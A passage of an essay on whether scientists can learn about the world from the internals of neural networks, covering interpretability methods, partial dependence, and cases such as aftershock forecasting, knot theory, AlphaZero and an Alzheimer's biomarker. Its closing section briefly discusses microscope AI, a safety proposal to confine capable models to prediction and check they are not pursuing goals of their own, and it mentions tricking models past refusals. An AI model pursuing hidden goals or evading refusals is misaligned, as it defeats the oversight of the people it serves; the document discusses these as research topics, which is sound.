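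We trust the key for the inverted photograph because we can check it against other pictures of Obama. Without such checks, we could choose a key that turns any fact about any model into some true claim, much as an unrestricted recoding can match any network to any algorithm. So the most important part of Sullivan's account is her demand for outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. While link uncertainty is high, a model provides only a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way the phenomenon could come about.

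To reduce link uncertainty for Schelling's model, a researcher could survey people about their preferences and their reasons for moving. For the melanoma network, she could test whether the same pigmentation differences predict biopsy results at other clinics. Doctors sometimes place a ruler next to a lesion that worries them, so a network might learn to associate rulers with cancer, and the key would then yield the claim that rulers may be signs of melanoma. That mistake is obvious, but few people would notice if the network relied on an unfamiliar skin texture produced by one clinic's lighting.

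### Five entitlements

Schelling chose the rules of his model, so he knew what each square and each move stood for. Kieval objects that Sullivan's account still depends on modellers dividing a model into parts and agreeing on what the parts denote, and people who build networks usually do neither. He thinks probes and interventions don't make up for this, because they explain the network's own activity. They may show that the network uses information from layer 3 in layer 4, but still give a scientist nothing she can use to reason about the target.

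To say what is missing, Kieval draws on Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*. On their account, a model is a scientific representation of a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Justifying a consequence takes five entitlements. Suppose a physicist uses the formula T = 2π√(L/g) to infer that a one-metre pendulum in her laboratory will take about two seconds to swing out and back. She needs:

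- **Derivation:** the formula really does give two seconds.
- **Characterization:** she interprets the symbols using what she knows about pendulums, so that L, for example, is the distance from the pivot to the centre of the weight.
- **Relevance:** the formula, interpreted in this way, can answer her question. It ignores air resistance, but she can tolerate an error of that size.
- **Measurement:** she has a sound way to measure L and a justified value for g.
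- **No defeaters:** no fact undermines the conclusion, such as a magnet under the bench.

The entitlements depend on one another. She can't justify a way of measuring L, for instance, until she has settled what L stands for.

Kieval accepts that people who work with networks can secure most of these five entitlements. Running a network secures derivation. The choice of data and input variables can secure measurement, and he reads Sullivan's work on idealization as showing that choices about design and data processing can secure relevance. But nobody characterizes the hidden layers in ordinary practice, so if all five are necessary, an ordinary network is not a scientific representation.

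Networks might count as scientific representations under a less demanding account. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Mauricio Suárez set two minimal conditions, that a representation points from the model to the target and not the reverse, and that it allows people to reason about the target. Kieval thinks networks could meet these conditions, but that such a weak account risks making representation trivial. Someone whose knee aches before it rains can use the knee to predict rain, but few would call the knee a scientific model of the weather.

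Khalifa and colleagues try to explain what a model's parts denote by the inferences people are justified in making. In *Smugglers of reference*, Sartori (2026) argues that their account can't avoid relying on denotation between the model and the target. If he is right, a community can't give a hidden state a meaning just by agreeing to reason with it in a certain way.

### Theory in the design

Kieval's own proposal is that engineers can characterize a network indirectly, by building knowledge of the target into its design. His main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Distances in space obey the triangle inequality:

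d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

If amino acid A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can't be 12 units apart. AlphaFold2 processes amino acids in threes when it updates its information about pairs, which encourages its estimated distances to obey this rule but doesn't guarantee that they will. Kieval slightly overstates this when he says the design requires them to obey it. Still, the design gives engineers some reason to expect that what the network learns will reflect real proteins, even if they can't say what any activation means. Kieval concludes that networks function as scientific representations only when their designs encode theory in this way. He calls the resulting justification "inductive, local, and provisional".

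ElemNet is a difficult case for that conclusion. No chemical theory shaped its generic layers, yet chemists can confirm by experiment that sodium and potassium behave alike, so the world-directed reading of the clusters is well supported. Sullivan can explain this easily, because evidence from outside the model reduced the link uncertainty. Kieval could reply that the network adds nothing to what the experiments show. That is fair for facts chemists already knew, but a generic network could also suggest a new grouping that experiments later confirm.

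An unstudied protein is a better case for Kieval. There is no independent evidence about its shape, but the triangle inequality holds for every protein, so the design gives the prediction some support before anyone does an experiment. The support is weak, because countless wrong shapes also obey the inequality. AlphaFold2's accuracy on proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured is much better evidence, and is the kind Sullivan asks for.

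The theory built into a network's design can also be false. Suppose an astronomer in 1600 had used a modern computer to build a network that could produce only circular orbits. The design would have suited the astronomy of the time, and the network would have predicted the Earth's position fairly well because the Earth's orbit is nearly circular. But it could never have learned that planets move in ellipses. It is therefore better to treat a theory-based design as one source of evidence about the link between model and target, and only as strong as the evidence for the theory. On this reading, Kieval's proposal fits within Sullivan's more general account. Neither specifies what a particular hidden state means, and Kieval accepts that the content of these states may remain inaccessible.

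### Getting an answer from the whole model

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) recommend that scientists stop trying to interpret a network's individual parts. Like Duede, they don't expect these parts to stand for features of the target. But they think the network as a whole can still represent aspects of the target, so a scientist can start with a question about the world and calculate an answer from the network's outputs.

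Their example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. She uses real data from Portuguese schools, which grade students from 0 to 20. A linear model gives

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. She can read the answer from the model: students who differ by one point in Portuguese differ on average by about 0.77 points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She then trains a three-layer network on all the recorded attributes, such as age and parents' education. This reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no weight in the network answers her question.

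What a network can tell her depends on its loss. With squared error, the best possible predictor, m, gives the average maths grade of students with the same recorded attributes. With absolute error it would give the median. Freiesleben and colleagues call a question identifiable if someone could answer it using the best possible predictor and some stated knowledge of the probabilities. Laura's question passes, because she can average the predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade, X₁:

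E(Y | X₁ = x₁) = E[m(X) | X₁ = x₁]

They call a function that performs such a calculation on a model a property descriptor. It has to be continuous, so that a network close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one. This particular descriptor is conditional partial dependence. The more common version, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001 and which people simply call partial dependence, averages over everyone instead:

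PD(x₁) = (1/n) Σ f(x₁, x₂ᵢ)

Here f is the trained network and x₂ᵢ is the other attributes of student i. To compute it, Laura gives every student the same Portuguese grade, keeps their other attributes unchanged, and averages the predictions.

This example uses four invented students and a network whose predictions happen to equal 4 + 0.5 × Portuguese grade + 0.5 × weekly hours of study.

| Student | Portuguese grade | Hours of study | Prediction | Prediction with grade set to 10 | Prediction with grade set to 14 |
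|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Bruno | 10 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Clara | 14 | 6 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Duarte | 14 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Average | 12 | 5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

Partial dependence rises by 2, from 11.5 to 13.5. Conditional partial dependence rises by 4, from 10.5, the average prediction for Ana and Bruno, to 14.5, the average for Clara and Duarte. They differ because the students with better Portuguese grades also study more. Laura asked how the grades are related among real students, so her answer is 4.

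Partial dependence also requires predictions for unusual cases, such as a student with a grade of 14 who studies two hours a week. None of the four is like that, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. The problem would be worse for ElemNet, because its inputs are shares that must add up to 1. Setting the share of sodium in CaS to 0.5 without changing the shares of calcium and sulfur would bring the total to 1.5, which is impossible for any compound. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an auditor may have reasons to try impossible inputs to understand the network, but they advise scientists who want to learn about the world to avoid them.

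Laura could also have averaged the students' actual maths grades without using a network. Freiesleben and colleagues think networks are useful when the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is hard to measure. If thousands of students had Portuguese grades but only a few hundred had taken a maths test, the network could estimate the missing maths results by interpolation. Its estimates would depend on the assumptions that guide the interpolation, so Kieval's question of whether the design suits the subject applies here too.

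This approach avoids Duede's problem, but it lets Laura ask only about variables that somebody has recorded, so she can't use it to discover a new property in the hidden layers. It also works poorly for images, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, because few scientific questions are about individual pixels.

### Two sources of error

Laura's answer can be wrong in two ways. Model error arises because she applies the descriptor to her trained network rather than the best possible predictor. Estimation error arises because she averages over a limited number of students. In the example by Freiesleben and colleagues, most of the uncertainty came from model error. The answer was quite precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students.

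One can estimate these errors by drawing new samples from the data, training a new network on each, and repeating the calculation. If five networks give 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6 for the rise in partial dependence between grades 10 and 14, the standard deviation is 0.45. With only five results, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard deviations either way, so the interval around a result of 2.0 would run from about 0.8 to 3.2. This interval may still be too narrow, because samples drawn from the same data overlap.

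The interval also depends on the assumption that the training procedure is unbiased, meaning that networks trained on many different datasets would on average match the best possible predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. A penalty on large weights, for example, might make all five estimates too small. The five networks would still agree fairly well, so the interval would not reveal the bias.

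### When partial dependence has a causal reading

Laura's results don't yet say what would happen to maths grades if the school improved its students' Portuguese. But Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a method for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

E(Y | do(X₁ = x₁)) = Σ E(Y | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂) P(x₂)

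The sum runs over the possible values of the other variables, X₂. If the network approximates the expected outcome well and X₂ meets the back-door criterion, partial dependence gives the causal effect of X₁ on Y. The criterion requires that no variable in X₂ is an effect of X₁, and that the variables in X₂ together block every "back-door path", a path in the causal diagram that connects X₁ to Y and starts with an arrow pointing into X₁. The second requirement roughly means taking account of every common cause of X₁ and Y.

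The data on the four students fit several causal stories:

- Hours of study improve both grades, and the grades have no other common cause. The criterion holds, and raising a student's Portuguese by four points would raise the maths grade by 2.
- Better Portuguese makes studying easier, so students study more, and there are no common causes. Hours of study are then an effect of Portuguese, and the total effect is 4. Partial dependence leaves out the part of the effect that comes from studying more.
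- An ambition that nobody recorded improves both grades. The effect of Portuguese on maths could then be 2, 4 or nothing at all.

The network and its predictions are the same in every story. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves a general version of the second result. Partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the change in a model's output when one variable changes and the others keep their previous values.

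The inference also depends on what the intervention is. Zhao and Hastie imagine that a student's study time determines her grade. A teacher could use the grade to estimate how long she studied, but giving her extra points would not make her have studied longer. Likewise, improving a student's Portuguese is a different intervention from raising her recorded grade.

Including more variables doesn't always help. Suppose that a selective school admits students who are strong in Portuguese or in maths. Among those it admits, anyone weak in Portuguese must be strong in maths, so the two skills would be negatively correlated even if they were unrelated among applicants. A network with admission as an input could learn this pattern. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for admission because admission is partly an effect of skill in Portuguese.

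Zhao and Hastie apply the method to house prices in 506 areas around Boston, using three kinds of model. Prices hardly changed with nitrogen oxide pollution until it reached a fairly high level, and then they fell. To interpret this causally, they assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other recorded variables, and that those variables block all the back-door paths. They say these assumptions rest only on their own judgment. The first is doubtful, since one of the variables is the share of poorer residents, and dirty air may drive richer people away. If it does, the curve leaves out part of pollution's effect on prices. Agreement among the three models wouldn't reveal this, because all three used the same variables.

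### Factors that the data can't single out

The back-door criterion applies to variables that already have names. To find new ones, a scientist might use unsupervised learning, which trains a network on data without labelled answers. The hope is that each number in the network's representation corresponds to one of the factors that produced the data. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the models and the data.

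Imagine many pictures of a dot. Its horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂ are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These numbers are also independent, each follows the same bell curve, and together they determine the picture just as well. A network that learned u and v would fit the data exactly as well as one that learned z₁ and z₂, but changing u would move the dot diagonally and so change both original factors. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density; bell curves just make the algebra easy. For any such set, there are infinitely many alternative sets in which every new factor depends on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this remains true even with unlimited data.

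Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They also took settings that had scored well on one measure and one set of images and tried them on a different measure and set, both chosen at random. The result matched or beat a randomly selected model in only 54.9% of trials.

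The theorem does not rule out that real data have structure that favours the true factors. A scientist who relies on this has to say what the structure is. Locatello and colleagues suggest using additional information, such as a few labels, groups of images that share a factor, or the order of frames in a video. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

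Researchers can sometimes check the assumption in the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The method can recover a concept such as sentiment if it varies separately from the others, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it will recover only a mixture of them. A researcher who noticed this could collect pairs of reviews of the same film, one favourable and one hostile.

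### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues classify claims about networks using Pearl's ladder of causation, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. They illustrate it with language models that refuse harmful requests. A probe that can predict refusal from a layer's activations provides evidence of association. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, that is evidence about the effect of an intervention, though the change may not work against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a model that complied with a request would have refused it if one activation had been different.

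In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They don't conclude that half of the results are unreliable. The finding is about language, and it depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about a particular activation, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt with the same random seed and change that activation the second time. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is harder to test what a model would have done if it had not treated the request as harmful, because the researcher has to know which activations represent that judgment and which should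 stay the same.

Even a simple intervention relies on premises that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should disclose them. It lists three for activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another: the patched components include every pathway that matters, the patch activates no dormant pathway, and the score measures the property of interest.

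A world-directed reading makes a claim about the network and another about the world, and the first can be causal even when the second is only associational. Changing the activations of a pneumonia network in an experiment would be an intervention on the network, but anything it had learned about asthma would still be an association in hospital records.

| Inference | Added premise | How to check it |
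|---|---|---|
| From an intervention on a hidden state to the network's mechanism | The experiment covers every important pathway and activates no dormant one | Remove the state as well as inserting it, look for other pathways, and try new kinds of input |
| From a hidden state to a property of the target | A key connects them, and outside evidence supports the connection | Measure the property independently in new cases |
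| From a prediction to a case nobody has measured | The assumptions in the network's design hold for that case | Test the assumptions separately, and measure a sample of new cases |
| From the whole network to an average in the population | The network is close to the best predictor, and the averaged cases are realistic and representative | Retrain on resampled data and test on new cases, although some bias may remain hidden |
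| From partial dependence to a total causal effect | The other variables aren't effects of the chosen one, and they block every back-door path | Defend a causal diagram with knowledge of the subject, and run an experiment if possible |
| From learned factors to the factors behind the data | Some known structure in the data rules out the alternatives | Use data in which one factor changes alone, and compare runs with different seeds |

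## What happened when scientists drew conclusions about the world from the inside of a network?

When scientists have drawn conclusions about the world from the inside of a network, they could usually check them against facts they already knew, as chemists did with ElemNet's clusters. A few teams have tried to learn something new this way. One attempt led to a proved theorem. Another led to a physical claim that lost much of its support when two researchers replaced the network with a single neuron.

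### Where aftershocks occur

A large earthquake, or mainshock, changes the stress in the rock around it, and the new stress may trigger aftershocks. To forecast where they will occur, seismologists often calculate the Coulomb failure stress change on nearby faults:

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ

Here Δτ is the change in the stress pushing one side of a fault past the other, Δσ is the change in the stress pulling the two sides apart, and μ is a friction coefficient. A positive value means the fault is closer to slipping, and a negative value marks a "stress shadow", where aftershocks should be rare. For a straight fault whose sides slide past each other, the formula predicts low risk beside the fault and high risk in lobes beyond its ends.

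In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried to predict aftershock locations better than Coulomb stress did. They divided the rock around 118 mainshocks into cubes five kilometres wide and trained a network to predict which cubes would contain an aftershock within a year. For each cube, the network received the absolute values of the six independent components of the stress change, and their negatives. On mainshocks it had not seen, its AUC was 0.849, meaning that it ranked a cube with aftershocks above one without them about 85% of the time. The AUC for Coulomb stress was 0.583. Only about 6% of the cubes the network flagged contained aftershocks, so it was still far from a practical warning system.

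To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues then compared a map of its forecast for an idealized 60-kilometre fault with maps of 40 simpler quantities. They didn't examine its hidden layers. Three of the quantities each explained more than 98% of the variation in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a measure of how strongly the stress distorts the rock) and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. The team concluded that the network had identified "physical quantities that may control earthquake triggering".

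Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the forecasts with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with one neuron.

| Forecast based on | Fitted numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve stress inputs, six hidden layers | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Sum of the absolute stress components | 2 | 0.85 |
| Distance from the rupture and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

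The two fitted numbers in the middle row don't affect the score. The AUC depends only on how a forecast ranks the cubes, and logistic regression with one input ranks them by that input, so the 0.85 comes from the stress quantity alone. Mignan and Broccardo also pointed out that in 2017 DeVries and her colleagues had obtained about the same score from such quantities without a deep network.

According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Brendan Meade, the senior author of the 2018 paper, replied that the close match between the network and a simpler model was not new but "a core result of our paper". He had a point, since DeVries and colleagues had reported AUCs of 0.847 for both shear stress and the von Mises criterion. But his reply doesn't explain what the network added to the 2017 ranking.

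The model based on distance and slip does more damage to the physical reading. It is

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)])

where r is the distance from the rupture and d the average slip, both in metres. Since 1.16 is half of 2.32, the forecast depends only on r/√d. With a slip of one metre, the probability falls to 50% at about 24 kilometres, and with four metres at about 49. These probabilities are far too high to take literally, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. The ranking is what matters, and a formula with no stress in it ranks the cubes slightly better than the network does.

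Stress may still matter. Changes in stress are largest near a rupture, so distance may predict well only because it stands in for stress. Or stress may predict well because it stands in for something else that fades with distance. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A better test would compare places at the same distance from a rupture but with different changes in stress.

The dispute did not undermine the claim about the model. The comparison covered 40 quantities, including distance from the rupture, and the three stress quantities matched the network's forecast better than distance did. But a network whose only inputs are stresses will produce a forecast that looks like a function of stress, whatever aftershocks depend on.

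The inputs also limited what scientists could learn from the network about stress shadows. If the stress components at one place are the exact reverse of those at another, ΔCFS is positive at one and negative at the other. The network receives the same twelve numbers for both places, so it must make the same forecast for them. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, attributes the conflict with Coulomb stress to this unexplained choice of inputs. He also suggests that Coulomb stress might score about as well as the network if one assumed that the mainshock had relieved all the stress in the region, though he calls this speculation.

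Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, found that the network scored higher on its test data than on its training data, and suspected that information had leaked between them. Synced reports that DeVries and Meade rejected his claim and that the journal declined to correct the paper. Leakage could have inflated the network's score, but not the score of a single stress quantity, which ranks the cubes without training.

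### From a false conjecture to a theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Topologists study knots through invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, which gives the space around many knots a fixed shape with a definite volume. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) guessed that the algebraic and geometric invariants were related in a way no one had yet discovered.

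They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a long list of geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, so there was probably something to find. To see which inputs mattered, they calculated a saliency for each:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

This is how strongly the loss L responds to a small change in input xᵢ, averaged over the training examples. Three inputs stood out, all describing a surface that surrounds the knot like a tube. If we cut the tube open and lay it flat, we get a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes round it. If we place the parallelogram in the complex plane with λ on the horizontal axis, the three inputs are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

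Saliency can mislead, because it depends on the units of each input and on how much the network happened to rely on each of several related inputs. So Davies and colleagues trained a second network on these three inputs alone. Its accuracy was very similar, which showed that the three contain nearly all the information about the signature that the first network had extracted from the geometry.

The next step was human. The mathematicians plotted the three quantities against the signature and defined a new one, the natural slope:

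slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ)/|μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle, and it turned out to be close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is −18.6 and its signature is −8, so the slope differs from twice the signature by 2.6.

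The team first conjectured that this difference is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. The conjecture held in several large sets of knots, sampled in different ways, but it was false. Counterexamples come from giving q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. For large q, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit for every q, so no pair of constants satisfies the conjecture for all knots.

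All this twisting creates very short loops in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, which measures how narrow that space gets, therefore becomes very small, and it had been one of the next most salient inputs. With it, the mathematicians could state and prove a corrected relation. For some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

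Their calculations suggest that c may be as small as 0.3. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for the short loops.

The same project used attribution on a problem about symmetry. According to an old conjecture, certain polynomials can be calculated from a graph without any labels on its edges. A network predicted the polynomials fairly well, and the parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions contained an unexpectedly large share of one type of edge, although the network's input didn't include edge types. This led the mathematicians to a way of dividing the graph in two, and they proved that the polynomial can be calculated from the pieces. Their proof still used the labels to choose the division. They conjectured that any division of this type would work, which would prove the old conjecture, and checked this on about three million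 graphs. That check is not a proof, and the project's work on knots had already had a false start.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the knot and aftershock cases to defend scientists who rely on networks they can't interpret. He draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to accept it. The knot network contributed only to discovery. The proof doesn't mention the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the mathematicians had guessed the formula.

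One could object that saliency interprets the network, so the network was not opaque. Duede replies that the team applied saliency only to the inputs, whose meanings everyone already knew, and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This is right in principle. With 20 candidate inputs, for example, the team could train a network on each of the 1,140 sets of three. Nobody had to assign a meaning to a hidden neuron, so the case is compatible with his doubts about whether hidden parts have stable meanings.

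Duede's argument works less well for the aftershocks. He presents the three stress quantities as ones geophysicists had not considered relevant, and says they led to a better theory. But DeVries and colleagues say earlier studies had already proposed and used several of the quantities they compared, including changes in shear stress. Duede's paper also doesn't discuss Mignan and Broccardo's comparison, which they had published three years earlier.

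The distinction still helps explain what went wrong. The hypothesis drawn from the network was that certain stress quantities control where aftershocks occur. It needed independent evidence, but its main support was that these quantities predict aftershocks well. That is a reason to use them in forecasts, but it gives little reason to believe they are the cause, because distance predicts aftershocks equally well. In topology, a proof settles whether a hypothesis is true, but seismologists need new observations to reduce what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

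Duede is also too strict about networks whose outputs scientists treat as findings, such as predicted protein structures. He thinks a record of accurate predictions usually falls short of a discipline's standards, so scientists would need to understand the network's reasoning. But regulators approve drugs that do well in trials even when nobody understands how they work. Similarly, a good record on suitable cases can be enough to justify a prediction, even if an explanation would need more support.

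### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to people.

They assumed that a concept is a direction v in a layer's activation space. For each concept, they looked for the direction that solves

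minimize Σ|vᵢ|, subject to constraints that express the concept

Minimizing this sum sets most entries to zero, so the direction involves few neurons. Some concepts were about plans, so the constraints compared sequences of positions from AlphaZero's search as well as single positions.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most candidates with two filters. A concept had to contain information present in the activations for AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent that didn't know the concept could learn it and use it to do better at a task. Passing the second filter shows that a direction holds useful information, but not that AlphaZero relies on it to choose moves. The researchers acknowledge that establishing a causal link between concepts and predictions is difficult.

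To test whether people could learn the remaining concepts, the researchers turned them into chess puzzles. In one, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

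Four grandmasters is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate learning a concept from getting used to the puzzles, or from noticing that the answer tends to be a surprising move. A comparison group that studied unrelated positions would help.

The puzzles also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer. Agreement with a much stronger player is good evidence of better chess, but the evidence would be more convincing if the grandmasters went on to win more games, or if a different chess program chose the same moves. But chess avoids a problem that the earthquake researchers had, because the data, as with Othello-GPT, were games played under the exact rules and so couldn't misrepresent the game.

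### Biological features, new and old

Most features that researchers have found in models of proteins and genomes match things biologists could already name. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein language model, and found features for known binding sites and structural patterns. They also used the features to suggest labels that were missing from protein databases. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, found features that mark the boundaries of coding regions in genes. Biologists had already established these facts by other means, so the matches are good evidence that the models contain real biology but add little to what biologists know. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is working with the Mayo Clinic to look for patterns in genomic models that Goodfire says may go beyond current human understanding.

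One claim to have learned about the world from inside a network concerns Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells, and Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the model to use these changes.

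Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the activations in the last layer. The researchers then broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Gradients are weaker evidence that a model uses a feature than the swaps and ablations in the language-model experiments, because they describe the effect of very small changes, but they did give the researchers a hypothesis to test.

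The test did not use Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data, and fitted a logistic regression to them. With thousands of candidates and only 81 people, some candidates will look useful by chance, and they will tend to look useful again when the same people are resampled. The important result therefore comes from a separate group of 25 people from a different study. The table gives the AUC of several such models in that group, with 95% confidence intervals.

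| Type of information | AUC | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the intervals are too wide for us to be confident that it is better than methylation. With only 25 people, one person can noticeably change the AUC. If 12 had Alzheimer's, the AUC would summarize 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person. Each patient would appear in 13 of those pairs and could shift the AUC by up to 0.08.

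The correlation could also be an artefact of how the data were collected. If the samples from patients stood longer in the laboratory than the others, for example, more blood cells would have burst and released long pieces of DNA. Goodfire says that interpretability can't tell real biology from such an artefact. Testing a separate group of people helps, because an artefact would have to be present in both studies to produce the same result. The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51, which is some evidence that it isn't picking up a general sign of brain disease.

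One part of the argument deserves less weight. The researchers found that the activations for fragments of increasing length form a U-shaped curve, and suggested that its bends mark biologically meaningful lengths, such as 167 units, the typical length of DNA wound around one protein spool plus its connecting piece. But they describe the curve as bending least near 167 in one passage and most there in another. Since either result could seem meaningful, the curve is not much of a test of their suggestion.

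Goodfire and Prima Mente both have an interest in the result. Goodfire lists Prima Mente as a customer that wanted to narrow down its model's signals as a step towards regulatory approval, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente also hopes to design treatments. Goodfire's marketing page, *Life Sciences*, calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. The research report describes the work more cautiously, as a proof of concept with tests on larger groups under way, and presents interpretability as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first.

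That fairly describes what the network contributed. Researchers had already used fragment length to detect cancer, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without Pleiades, but according to Goodfire, nobody had done so systematically. In the aftershock case, by contrast, researchers had tested the simple quantities the year before.

### Learning from a model without letting it act

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making this kind of discovery the main use of very capable models. Evan Hubinger described the idea, known as microscope AI, in 2020 and credited it to Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. Developers would train a model only to predict data, then use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't pursuing goals of its own. People would study what it had learned and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Because the model would never act, it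 couldn't directly do harm, even if its developers had misjudged it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, uses the term for knowledge discovery in general. It argues that networks can find complex patterns in huge datasets that older statistical methods would miss. It counts the AlphaZero study among the early examples, and also lists a study that used a network to identify which features of defendants' faces influence judges' decisions.

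The Alzheimer's work shows how the safety proposal might work on a small scale. If the result holds up, a doctor could use a test with 11 measurements and see how each one affects the score, without running the seven-billion-parameter model. The knot theorem went further because mathematicians no longer need the network.

But these researchers extracted only modest hints. Studying the knot network drew attention to three numbers, and people supplied the definition of slope, the counterexamples and the proof. Studying Pleiades drew attention to fragment length. Nobody extracted a whole theory from a network, and if Duede is right that what networks represent is largely global, nobody should expect to extract one piece by piece. A society that relied on microscope AI would need many such hints and an independent check of each. In medicine a check can take years, while a rival who lets a model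 make the decisions benefits immediately.

Probes are of limited use for discovery because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, they can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label. Few people have both the machine-learning skills and the subject knowledge needed to recognize a significant new pattern. The review also recommends comparing interpretability with methods that don't use it. The aftershock dispute supports that advice, since a ranking of simple quantities had already given the answer. Because companies have financial interests and publish selectively, outsiders can't tell how many searches found nothing.

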